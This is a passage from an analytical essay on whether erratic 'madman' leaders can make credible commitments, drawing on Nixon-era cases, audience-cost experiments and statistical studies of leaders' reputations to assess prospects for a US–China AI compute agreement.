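The most direct test, *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019), found evidence against the idea that a leader with a poor reputation has nothing to lose. The experiment, run during the transition after the 2016 election, described a president who made a threat and backed down, and named him as Donald Trump, as Barack Obama or only as "The President". Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump, even though Democrats already doubted his credibility. This result is consistent with Levendusky and Horowitz's finding that partisanship made little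 difference to the penalty.

Some evidence from that period is less reassuring. In April 2017 Trump ordered air strikes on Syria after years of publicly opposing them, a reversal close to "backing in". The next month, the political scientists Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in *The Washington Post* that his supporters did not care about the change. The results may differ because people who liked the strikes had no reason to mind the reversal, while the president in the experiment had made a threat and achieved nothing by it.

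Evers and colleagues also ran their experiment before Trump took office. Since then Americans have watched him reverse course on tariffs and much else, and one more reversal may surprise them less than it would have in 2016. In the experiment, both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying it was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. If that phrase, which contains no new information, is enough to soften the penalty, audience costs will not keep a leader who is willing to use it from backing down.

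A second-term US president also has no further election to lose, because the Constitution bars a third term. Voters can still punish his party, and a weakened president gets less from Congress, but these penalties fall partly on other people. A president who is impulsive, or who doesn't care what happens to the party after he leaves, may give them little weight.

In the earlier model, an extra penalty of 4 cut the volatile leader's chance of a breach within sixteen quarters from 94 to 2 percent. If that penalty were an audience cost and a plausible excuse halved it, the chance would be 31 percent. If loyal supporters removed the penalty, the chance would return to 94 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a partner should ask how large the penalty would be after the leader has explained himself. Real presidents do explain themselves, but most of the experiments that measure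 the larger, unexcused penalty describe a president who stays silent.

### Public concern about AI

Voters seem more likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise on AI than on most subjects. American polls in 2026 found broad concern about AI among Republicans as well as Democrats, so a president who broke an AI safety agreement would displease many of his own supporters, and party loyalty would protect him less. The public would also be reacting to the policy itself, not only to the president's inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard's search and the experiments in *Trade Rage* both suggest that people react most strongly when they dislike the policy itself.

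Voters who tell pollsters they worry about AI may not punish a president for breaking an AI agreement. They can worry about AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Their concern may also be about other AI issues, such as jobs, children's safety or fraud, and someone who wants stricter rules for chatbots may have no view on a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The same person may fear both an accident and a Chinese lead, and a president who left an agreement would appeal to the second fear. AI companies, their investors and defence officials follow the subject closely and have more access to a president than worried voters do, and many of them would gain from a looser limit.

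The concern would matter more if an agreement set terms that people could check. Almost nothing would clearly violate a promise to "develop AI responsibly." If the agreement included a published limit on training runs and regular public reports on compliance, journalists and opposition politicians could point out when the government had exceeded the limit. An accident would also draw attention, but the political penalty would then come too late to prevent it.

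Leaders partly control how much breaking a promise abroad hurts them at home. In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, Hyde and Saunders (2020) reviewed the research on democracies and autocracies and proposed that a government's institutions set a default level of constraint from its domestic audience, generally higher in democracies. Leaders can raise or lower that level somewhat, so an autocrat can sometimes be as constrained as a democratic president. Hyde and Saunders add that autocrats and democratic leaders cannot do this with equal ease, frequency or risk.

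An American president who wanted Beijing to believe him could announce the terms himself, bring leading members of both parties to the signing and ask Congress to hold regular hearings on compliance. (Whether Congress or the courts could legally stop him from leaving the agreement is a separate question.) Xi could publish the same terms in the party's newspapers and assign senior officials to answer for them. He has more to lose by inviting officials to judge his decisions, which would make this a stronger signal in one respect than an American press conference, but also means he probably won't do it.

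A volatile leader can take these steps when he favours the agreement and weaken them when he turns against it. He can dismiss the officials who write the compliance reports, stop publishing the reports, and persuade his supporters that the critics are working for the other side. Cancelling the hearings and stopping the reports does not break the cap, but it reduces the political penalty he would face at home for breaking it. The other government would see at least some of these changes and could begin to prepare.

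## Did Nixon's madman tactics work, and did his agreements last?

Richard Nixon is the best-documented case of a leader who tried to benefit from seeming irrational. Within a few years, he signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union that lasted almost three decades and gave South Vietnam assurances that were worthless within months. These commitments had very different support behind them, so his presidency allows a comparison of how one leader's promises fared under different conditions.

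### The madman idea

The name "madman theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the memoir of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which describes a conversation during the 1968 campaign. *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory* (Krepon, 2015) quotes the passage, in which Nixon wanted Hanoi to think that he "might do anything to stop the war". Aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

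A memoir published ten years after the conversation is weak evidence by itself. Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* recounts a lunch at which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later told a historian that there had never been a madman theory. But a 1972 record shows Kissinger telling a Defense Department official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". Burr and Kimball (2015), historians who spent years getting such papers declassified, first published the record.

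Nixon's confidence in his madman tactics rested partly on a doubtful account of how the Korean War ended. He had been vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning passed to China through India's prime minister had helped end the war. When Eisenhower repeated this to Lyndon Johnson in 1965, a State Department official searched the files and found only vaguer messages. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, give more weight to Stalin's death, the conventional bombing of North Korea and the Communist negotiators' eventual willingness to compromise than to the warning.

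### Threats to Hanoi and a secret alert

Nixon began with feints. In the spring of 1969 the US Navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port. This produced no concessions, so in July Nixon asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to warn North Vietnam that he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had reached no solution by 1 November. Meanwhile, his staff drafted Duck Hook, a plan to mine North Vietnam's harbours and bomb its cities and industry. A related paper from September listed options for using nuclear weapons against mountain passes and railway lines.

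Nixon dropped the attack in October. Opponents of the war had called large demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, and he feared that escalating between them would make the protests worse. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, also doubted that the bombing would be decisive. The deadline passed and nothing happened. Sainteny's warning had been secret and unwritten, so Nixon faced no public penalty for abandoning it, and the domestic pressure on him was against carrying it out.

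Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert instead of the attack, and it ran from 13 to 30 October. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reconstructs what the forces did. Bomber crews stopped training flights so that more aircraft could stand ready on the ground. Commands went silent on the radio, more missile submarines put to sea, and warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. Destroyers shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. In the last days, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew eighteen-hour patrols over the far north. In his diary for 17 October, Haldeman recorded Kissinger saying that the "signal-type activity" was meant to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Moscow supplied most of Hanoi's weapons, and Nixon hoped that worried Soviet leaders would press Hanoi to make concessions.

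The madman tactic depended on frightening the Soviets, but Laird assured Nixon in the Defense Department's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969) that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". The commanders carrying out the alert did not know what it was for. Even General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained afterwards that he could hardly measure its success when "the objectives of the test are unknown" (the letter is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*).

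In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judged that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective. They found that commanders resisted some orders, ignored or reinterpreted others, and were most vigorous in carrying out those that suited their own organisations, so the alert was only "loosely coupled" to what the president wanted.

A long-planned exercise called High Heels would send practice messages about using nuclear weapons during the same weeks, and intelligence officials worried that Soviet listeners might connect them with the real bomber alert. Laird cut the exercise back to a few offices around Washington.

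### Did Moscow notice?

Historians disagree about how much of this reached the Soviet leaders. A column in Common Dreams, *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005), assumes they knew what the bombers were doing. Krepon also thinks that Moscow noticed, and that Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, correctly read the mixed messages as a bluff. But the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), an updated collection of the documents, reports no sign of the alert in the memoirs of Dobrynin or of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Burr and Kimball had no access to the Soviet archives, so the question remains open.

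The best evidence from the time is the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*, written on 27 October 1969. Analysts found only a few unusual Soviet movements and had other explanations for most of them. For example, two Soviet ships in the Red Sea had turned back on 21 October, but three American ships were nearby and Somalia had just had a coup. The analysts saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no "acute concern". Soviet sailors and radar operators probably saw parts of the operation. It is much less certain that anyone in the Kremlin connected these sightings and linked them to Vietnam, and nothing suggests that anyone there was frightened.

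Dobrynin's behaviour also supports this. On 17 October he telephoned Kissinger to ask for a meeting with Nixon, and Kissinger hoped for a "big break" on Vietnam. The nuclear alert aimed at the Soviet Union was still under way when they met. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin opened the meeting by proposing a date for talks in Helsinki on limiting nuclear arms.

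Neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris changed, and the armistice came more than three years later. Another reason the threat may have been hard to believe is that Kissinger had told Dobrynin in May 1969 that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided "a fairly reasonable interval" passed first. Dobrynin had little reason to think that a president would risk nuclear war over an outcome he had already said he could accept.

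State Department historians with access to the classified files found no definitive explanation for the alert. Some evidence points to Vietnam. Haldeman's diary links the alert to the war, and Kissinger had asked for a plan built around 1 November, the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. But Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. There was some reason to fear one, since documents from the National Security Archive show that a KGB officer had asked an American how Washington would react to such an attack. Defenders of the tactic can argue that the alert might have worked because no attack came, although China had agreed to border talks with the Soviet Union before the alert began.

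A better defence of the madman theory is that Nixon never really tried it. His alert was designed not to alarm, so it cannot show what an alarming one would have achieved. That is fair, but Krepon points out that Nixon could not scare the Kremlin enough without also scaring the American public and his allies. Most elected leaders would have the same difficulty. Defenders might prefer to cite the Middle East war of October 1973, when Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level after Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send Soviet troops to Egypt. Brezhnev never sent them, but Burr and Kimball think he was bluffing, in which case the alert did not stop him.

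### The letters to Thieu

By October 1972 Kissinger had a draft settlement with Hanoi that would withdraw American troops from South Vietnam but let North Vietnamese troops stay. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. Nixon tried to persuade him in private letters, promising in November "swift and severe retaliatory action" if Hanoi broke the agreement.

In December Nixon also used bombing to show Thieu how he would enforce a settlement. His *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu* (1972), dated the day before American bombers began an eleven-day campaign against North Vietnam, presented the bombing partly as a sample of how he would answer violations. Burr and Kimball go further and argue that he aimed the late-1972 bombing more at Thieu than at Hanoi. In his *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu* of 5 January 1973, Nixon promised to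 "respond with full force" if Hanoi broke the settlement. He made this promise and continued aid conditional on Thieu accepting the settlement, and Thieu gave in later that month.

The bombing was an expensive signal that Nixon was willing and able to attack North Vietnam in December 1972, but Thieu needed to know what an American president would do in 1974 or 1975. Thieu had to keep his side of the bargain at once, because the American troops left within sixty days of the signing, while Nixon had to act only if Hanoi attacked. Only a small circle of people had agreed to Nixon's side of the bargain. In his *Backchannel Message* (1973), Kissinger sent the ambassador in Saigon another of the letters and told him to deliver it without getting into extensive discussion. Congress had not voted on the assurances, and most of its members did not know about them.

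In the summer of 1973 Congress banned spending on American combat in Indochina after 15 August. Nixon could no longer lawfully do what he had promised, though he remained president until he resigned over the Watergate scandal in August 1974. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, his successor, Gerald Ford, asked Congress for emergency military aid and did not get it. Saigon fell on 30 April.

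Nixon may not have meant the promise the way Thieu understood it. In October 1972 he told an aide that South Vietnam "doesn't have to survive forever", only for a reasonable time, and in 1974 Kissinger said of the settlement, "I thought it might be a two-year thing". An article on the History News Network allows that the two men may have intended to re-enter the war. Thieu could not tell whether he had an insincere assurance or a sincere one that Congress could cancel.

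### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972, between the threats and the letters, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow. It limited defences against nuclear missiles, on the reasoning that a country able to shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. Each side could keep two defended sites with a hundred interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

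The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Each government could check the other's compliance by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal evidence from them. A standing commission of American and Soviet officials handled complaints in private. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice, on the same terms that START later used.

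These arrangements faced two serious tests in the 1980s. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted that it was a violation, and they took it down. Because such radars take years to build, it had never come into operation, and the United States had been able to protest before it lost anything.

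The other test came in 1985, when Ronald Reagan's administration announced that the treaty, properly read, permitted trials of new kinds of missile defence in space. Senators led by Sam Nunn objected that this was not the treaty the Senate had approved, and Congress withheld money for trials that went beyond the traditional reading. In December 2001 George W. Bush, who wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

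### What explains the difference?

| | Threats to Hanoi, 1969 | Letters to Thieu, 1972–73 | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval outside the White House | None | None | Senate, 88 to 2 |
| Evidence of compliance before the crucial moment | None | None | Satellite images, regular meetings |
| What the other side could do about a breach | Nothing needed | Very little | Build more missiles and defences |
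| Outcome | Deadline passed without an attack | Congress barred the promised response within seven months | In force for almost thirty years |

These cases suggest that a promise lasts longer when people other than its maker have agreed to it and can defend it. Nunn could fight for the ABM Treaty because the Senate had voted on it. Senators could not defend the letters in the same way because they had never seen them. But these are three promises by one president, and they differ in many ways besides their legal form.

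The most serious rival explanation is that limiting missile defences suited both sides, so the promise was easy to keep. Missile defences of the period were expensive and unreliable, and State Department historians describe how a weakening economy and a tightening budget were constraining Nixon's defence plans. In 1976 the United States closed the one site it was allowed, having decided it was not worth the money.

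SALT II, a later treaty limiting missiles and bombers, helps separate the effect of shared interest from that of ratification. Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979 and the Senate never voted on it, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years, so shared interest can evidently sustain an agreement for a time without ratification. In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by it. He disliked the ABM Treaty too, but he tried to reinterpret it instead of withdrawing, and met resistance in Congress. The president and the adversary were the same in both cases, and the ratified treaty proved harder to abandon. The comparison is imperfect, because Reagan had bombers ready that would exceed the SALT II limits while his space defences were still mostly research, so leaving the ABM Treaty would have gained him less.

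South Vietnam's weakness also matters, because Thieu could only complain about a breach, while the Soviet Union could answer one with thousands of warheads. Yet South Korea was weak too in 1953, when its president, Syngman Rhee, objected to an armistice that Washington wanted. Rhee held out for a mutual defence treaty, which the Senate approved. American troops stayed and the treaty is still in force, so a weak ally can get a promise that lasts. It is hard to say whether the treaty or the troops did more to make it last, but Carter ended a similar treaty with Taiwan, where few American troops remained.

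Nixon was not especially erratic in his dealings with Moscow. Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin, June 11, 1969* records the ambassador saying that he had been impressed by the administration's "deliberateness and precision". Nixon could still shock the Soviets, as when he mined Haiphong harbour in earnest two weeks before the Moscow summit, but they received him anyway. They seem to have seen him as a hard bargainer whose purpose they understood, so the treaty's success is poor evidence that legal form can make an unpredictable leader's promises credible. It is better evidence that a treaty can outlast the leader who signed it. Once it was in force, Moscow no longer had to rely on Nixon's character, and the limits on missile defence survived his resignation, even though that resignation removed Thieu's last hope.

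### Why hawks find arms control easier

Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans suspected him of being soft on Moscow. That gave him an advantage in getting those 88 votes that was unrelated to seeming mad. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" refers to the same advantage.

The usual explanation is that voters can infer more about an agreement when a hawk signs it than when a dove does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all possible agreements with a rival are good for the country. A dove, who favours cooperation, signs any of them, so voters still see a 50 percent chance that an agreement the dove signs is good. A hawk, who distrusts the rival, signs all the good ones but only one in five of the bad, so the chance that an agreement the hawk signs is good rises to 83 percent.

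Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* with survey experiments in which Americans read about presidents with hawkish or dovish reputations. Hawks had an easier time at home than doves when they made a conciliatory move toward an adversary. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk and tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The advantage held whether the effort succeeded or failed.

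Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, used an experiment and historical cases to study arms control. They argue that dovish leaders can win approval for agreements too, but must make larger concessions to the hawks whose endorsement reassures everyone else. Barack Obama promised some $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for the New START treaty of 2010, which the Senate approved by 71 to 26. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had no verification provisions of its own, and the Senate approved it by 95 to 0. Hawkish leaders may still have to make concessions, though. Laird made his support for Nixon's 1972 agreements depend on money for a new submarine and a new bomber. And if senators examine a hawk's treaty less closely, they may approve a weak one.

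The inference above works only because voters know what the hawk wants and can see that signing goes against his inclinations. If an erratic leader signs three in five of the good agreements and three in five of the bad, depending on his mood, his signature leaves the chance that an agreement is good at 50 percent, exactly where the dove's left it. A leader can be both hawkish and erratic, in which case his habit of reversing himself reduces the advantage that his long hawkish record would have given him.

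A hawkish reputation helps a leader get an agreement approved, but it doesn't necessarily help keep the agreement in force. Voters who trust a hawk's judgment when he signs may trust it again when he says the other side has cheated. An American president with a hawkish record on China may be the easiest way for Beijing to win Senate votes for an AI treaty, but only if the Senate votes while he still wants one.

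## What do data and experiments show about leaders seen as mad?

Nixon's nuclear alert is a single case, and the people he wanted to frighten may never have learned of it. To find out whether seeming mad usually helps a leader, political scientists have to compare many leaders, which requires a measure of how erratic each one seems.

### Measuring unpredictability

The simplest measure is a count of how often newspapers call a leader crazy or erratic. This measures reputation, which foreign governments react to when they know little else about a leader. But it misses leaders whom journalists ignore, and it doesn't separate journalists' judgment of a leader from their dislike.

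Political psychologists analyse leaders' speeches and interviews instead. In leadership trait analysis, which the political scientist Margaret Hermann developed, researchers compare how often a leader uses tentative words like "possibly" with how often they use words like "certainly". The scores describe a style of thinking, and researchers can track them over time. However, aides write many speeches, and a leader can rant in public while his government does nothing unusual.

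In expert surveys, specialists rate leaders on traits such as emotional stability. McManus points out that two psychologists who examine the same person often disagree, and that judging someone from afar is even harder. Experts also learn about foreign leaders partly from newspapers, so survey ratings and counts of press reports can agree because both draw on the same coverage.

Economists measure uncertainty about policy rather than the person who makes it. Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello and colleagues, for example, track the share of newspaper articles that discuss both trade policy and uncertainty. In the spring of 2025, Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, paused many of them a week later and raised those on China to 145 percent. The index reached record levels that spring, well above its peak during the trade war of his first term.

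A partner can learn less from a record like that about how reliable a leader will be on AI than it might expect. Uncertainty about trade can rise because a court may strike down a tariff or another country may retaliate, even if the leader is steady. It can also stay low under a leader who is predictably hostile. And a president could change tariffs every week while leaving an AI agreement alone for years.

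### Counting "crazy" in the news

McManus published the first large statistical test of the madman theory in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2021. Her assistants searched English-language newspapers from 1986 to 2010 for passages in which "leader", "president" or "prime minister" appeared near "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". According to the *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*, they checked each result by hand and kept those that described a serving leader or that leader's policies. They left out descriptions of a leader's words or tone.

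Because newspapers write far more about some countries than others, McManus divided each count by the number of articles she would expect about a typical leader of that country. For example, if newspapers called one president crazy in 100 of an expected 50,000 articles and another in 10 of an expected 1,000, the second would score five times as high, although far fewer people would have read the insult. Abdalá Bucaram had the highest score for any year. He embraced the nickname "El Loco" (the madman) and governed Ecuador for six months before its Congress removed him in 1997 for mental incapacity.

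More than 95 percent of leader-years (one leader in one year) scored zero. McManus counted the top 15 percent of the remaining scores as strong madness reputations and the rest as slight ones. Saddam Hussein of Iraq, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Kim Jong Il of North Korea all had strong reputations in some years. Tony Blair and George W. Bush never had more than slight ones.

McManus then studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She first examined which leaders other states targeted. Her data paired each state with its possible targets, mostly neighbours and major powers, in each year, and a dispute began in about 0.7 percent of these cases. Other states were nearly six times as likely to start a dispute with a leader with a strong reputation for madness as with one who had none, which would put the yearly chance for each pair at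 about 4 percent. They were only 1.4 times as likely to do so if the leader had a slight reputation for madness.

Her other test covered 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets responded with a threat or force in 42 percent of them. They were about 40 percent more likely to do so when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. If seeming mad frightened targets into giving way, they should have responded like this less often.

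### How solid are these results?

The result about which leaders get targeted is the more robust of the two. It held in every check in the tables McManus published with a later correction, including checks that changed the cut-off for a strong reputation or left American newspapers out of the count.

The result about how targets respond rests on very few cases. Leaders with strong madness reputations started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. A 40 percent increase means a response rate of about 59 percent instead of 42, or two or three more responses across 14 disputes. The result is no longer statistically significant if reputations are averaged over five years, or if the count leaves out quotations from politicians and other people.

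Quotations matter because governments have reasons to call their enemies mad. Yitzhak Shamir, Israel's prime minister, called Saddam Hussein "this crazy man" in February 1991, while Iraq was firing missiles at Israeli cities. Hostility can lead to both the insult and the attack, so a reputation for madness may partly reflect which leaders Western governments already opposed. McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the year before, but that can't remove it, because the confrontation with Iraq lasted more than a decade. Dropping American newspapers doesn't fully solve it either, since the remaining ones were all in English.

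Leaders with strong reputations for madness did not behave much like the leaders madman theory describes. After McManus controlled for their recent conflicts, they were not significantly more likely than other leaders to start a dispute. When another state started one with them, they retaliated less often than other leaders. Some may have been more cautious than their press coverage suggested, which would be a reason for a partner to study a leader's conduct as well as his image.

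A target's silence also doesn't prove that the other side succeeded, because a government that doesn't respond with force may be giving in or may be ignoring a threat it doesn't believe. In an earlier version of the research, *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage*, McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) used data up to 2005, added "unpredictable" and "erratic" to the search and set a different threshold for "really mad" leaders. They found that targets hit back in 43 percent of disputes started by "really mad" leaders and 57 percent of those started by "sane" ones, the opposite of the later result. Yet the "really mad" leaders were about two-thirds less likely to win. Their opponents apparently let provocations pass without conceding anything.

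The 2021 article also contained an error in its measure of relative military strength. In the corrected results, a slight madness reputation helps leaders whose country has less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. A strong reputation does more damage in a dispute when the leader's own country is stronger.

McManus sees this as a sign of a commitment problem, because giving way to a powerful leader who may attack anyway is especially dangerous. That fits the argument that madness undermines assurances. But she also found that a seemingly mad leader's reputation did more to increase the chance of another state starting a dispute with him when his country was weaker. That looks more like powerful states confronting weak governments they dislike than like fear of what a madman will do after a concession.

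### One obsession or many

A single score for madness also groups together leaders whom opponents saw very differently. In her 2019 case studies, McManus classified four leaders in two ways. The first was whether opponents thought the leader pursued extreme aims rationally or failed to weigh consequences at all. The second was whether opponents saw this behavior on particular matters or on everything.

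| What opponents believed | On particular matters | On everything |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates, but has extreme aims | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| Does not weigh consequences | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar Gaddafi |

McManus argues that a leader does best when opponents see him as extreme about one issue and are bargaining over that issue. Hitler got the Sudetenland when he was seen this way, but he lost the advantage when he occupied Prague and the British stopped believing that his aims were limited. Khrushchev never got Western troops out of West Berlin, and the reputations of Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi helped them little. McManus chose one case to illustrate each type of reputation and warns that other factors also affected the outcomes, so the four cases can make her argument plausible but can't establish it.

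For an AI agreement, it matters which subjects a leader is erratic about. Beijing might see an American president as wildly unpredictable on trade but fairly steady on AI safety, and so trust his AI promises more than his general reputation would justify. This works only if trade and AI safety stay separate. AI depends on advanced chips, which are also traded goods, so a tariff dispute could easily spread to an agreement on compute.

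### What experiments add

Unlike statistical studies of real disputes, experiments can separate a leader's reputation from everything else about the country, because researchers randomly assign people to read about an erratic leader or an ordinary one. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five such survey experiments and found more support for the madman theory than most earlier research had. Perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, and in some circumstances people were more willing to give way to a leader who seemed erratic.

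Seeming mad also significantly reduced the leader's support at home. *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, an essay in Responsible Statecraft, explains that voters value competence and are unlikely to see it in someone who seems crazy. Losing support at home can also weaken the leader abroad, since foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular president can keep up a costly threat for long.

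Voters' disapproval of a president who seems mad differs from audience costs, which are the political penalty for breaking his word. Voters may disapprove of him just as much while he keeps it. Their disapproval might even give him a reason to sign an AI agreement and stick to it, because a long, uneventful agreement would make him look more competent. But he would have to notice the disapproval and care about it.

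In other psychological experiments, cited by McManus, negotiators who showed anger or emotional volatility won larger concessions. These experiments are good evidence that volatility can help someone get a deal. But laboratory negotiations usually end when the parties agree, so they don't test whether the other side would trust a volatile negotiator to keep the deal for years afterward, which matters most for an AI pause.

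Survey experiments have a related weakness, which is that their respondents are members of the public reading a short description of an invented crisis. Officials who deal with a real leader have intelligence reports, years of observation and advisers who disagree with one another. They may find a pattern in behaviour that looks random to the public, or recognise more clearly than the public how little pattern there is.

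### Trump, allies and rivals

Trump's trade policy is the most prominent recent test of seeming mad as a bargaining method. In 2017, according to Responsible Statecraft, he told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to tell the South Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" rather than give them thirty days to make concessions on their trade agreement with the United States. South Korea accepted modest changes to the agreement the following year.

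That sentence shows why the tactic is awkward for AI agreements. If the Koreans believed it, they had little reason to rely on the agreement after making their concessions. South Korea could live with that doubt because trade happens one shipment at a time, and its companies could adjust if the terms changed. A country that had stopped training its best AI models would have more to lose if the other side suddenly pulled out.

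Trump's 2025 tariffs brought mixed results. The European Union, Israel and Vietnam offered to lower their trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions in a trade deal. Defenders of Trump's approach can fairly count these as gains. But all of these governments depended heavily on the American market, and several also relied on American military protection. They might have made similar offers to a president who seemed rational and threatened the same tariffs.

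China, a rival with more means to retaliate, raised its own tariffs instead. In April, after investors and businesses became alarmed, Trump paused many of the new tariffs on other countries. In May he cut the tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent. China reduced its own tariffs in return but made none of the specific, substantive concessions he had sought. Responsible Statecraft argues that these reversals may have shown that Trump was less crazy than he wanted his adversaries to think, and that they taught Xi that Trump had a "pain point".

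A leader who backs down when the harm is great enough is a better partner for an agreement than one who doesn't. If rising prices and falling markets can make a president abandon a threat, a comparable penalty might also make him keep a promise. However, the markets reacted within days because tariffs raise costs for many companies at once. Leaving an AI agreement might please investors in AI companies, at least at first, so the same sensitivity to markets could encourage him to leave.

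Lawfare gives another reason to doubt that a leader can gain much from seeming mad. Reputations tend to form early in a leader's time in office, and foreign observers will find the act convincing only if the leader is consistently erratic and shows complete disregard for the consequences. Most leaders can't keep that up, and one who did would also seem mad to the partners whose trust he needed for an agreement.

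### Signing with a leader one fears

The political scientist Yinlong Li found in a study in *Foreign Policy Analysis* that states were more likely to form nonaggression pacts, in which they promise not to use force against each other, when one leader had a reputation for madness. He combined McManus's reputation scores with a dataset of security treaties from 1986 to 2010. The chance that two states would form such a pact in a given year was about 0.2 percent when neither leader had a reputation for madness, and about 1 percent when one had a strong reputation for it. A slight reputation raised the 0.2 percent chance by only about a quarter.

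Li explains this partly by the fears of other states. A country next to a dangerous leader may be too weak to deter him alone and may have no ally willing to help. A pact costs much less than an arms build-up and may at least buy time. Consistent with this explanation, the effect of a strong reputation shrank with distance and was smaller when the threatened state had more alliances. Poland followed this logic when it signed nonaggression pacts with the Soviet Union in 1932 and Germany in 1934, and then sought a British guarantee in 1939 when the German pact had plainly become worthless.

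Leaders seen as mad also have reasons to sign pacts. Many are short of allies and trade, and a pact can ease their isolation. North Korea reached a nonaggression agreement with South Korea in 1991, while it was short of food and energy. A few peaceful gestures may also persuade other governments that a leader is extreme only about certain matters, which, by McManus's argument, is the most useful kind of reputation for madness.

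Li's finding has another possible explanation. Leaders with strong reputations were also more likely to form defence pacts and agreements to consult, so they may have made more security agreements of every kind. There were also few such leaders, which makes any estimate uncertain. Even so, the study shows that a government's willingness to sign with an erratic leader is poor evidence that it trusts him, since it may be signing because it does not trust him.

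An erratic leader's signature also does not show that he means to behave peacefully. Saudi Arabia had helped to pay for Saddam Hussein's war against Iran, which ended in 1988 and left a very large Iraqi army next door. In 1989, Saudi Arabia and Iraq signed a pact not to use force against each other or interfere in each other's internal affairs. Saddam Hussein was short of money and allies, and signing the pact was an easy way to seem reassuring.

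Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The invasion did not strictly break his pact with Saudi Arabia, since Kuwait was not a party to it, but the Saudi government did not wait to see whether he would respect the pact more than he had respected Kuwait's independence. Within days it agreed to let in American troops. In January 1991, while American and allied aircraft were bombing Iraq from Saudi bases, Iraqi soldiers crossed the border and briefly held the Saudi town of Khafji. By then either government could have accused the other of abandoning the pact.

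One failed pact doesn't prove that pacts with leaders seen as mad are useless. Other research has found that nonaggression pacts generally reduce conflict. Li's data cover when governments sign pacts but not whether they comply, and he leaves open whether leaders with reputations for madness break them more often than others do.

### From military threats to AI promises

Nobody has measured whether foreign governments believe an erratic leader's promises on AI, so the evidence has to come from military crises and trade, and some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

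The sixfold increase in disputes is a poor guide to AI agreements between major powers. Almost no leader of a major power had a strong madness reputation in the data, which end in 2010, before Trump or Xi took office. Few governments would start a military confrontation with a nuclear power because newspapers call its president crazy. They are more likely to protect themselves quietly, for example by keeping a hidden reserve of chips, cutting back their own AI training more slowly than they promised, or withholding details of an accident. None of this would appear in a list of military disputes, so a lack of open confrontation with an erratic leader would be weak evidence that other governments trusted him.

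If McManus is right that a strong reputation for madness hurts leaders more when their country is powerful, that finding would be more relevant, because the United States and China are the most powerful countries in AI and a concession to either could be hard to recover from. But the finding depends on the same handful of disputes as her result on how targets respond, and it describes how targets respond to threats, not whether they believe promises.

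The finding that an erratic leader's assurances are weak applies to AI more readily than the numbers do. If anything, the problem should be worse for AI, because a compute pause has to last for years, while a military crisis may end in weeks.

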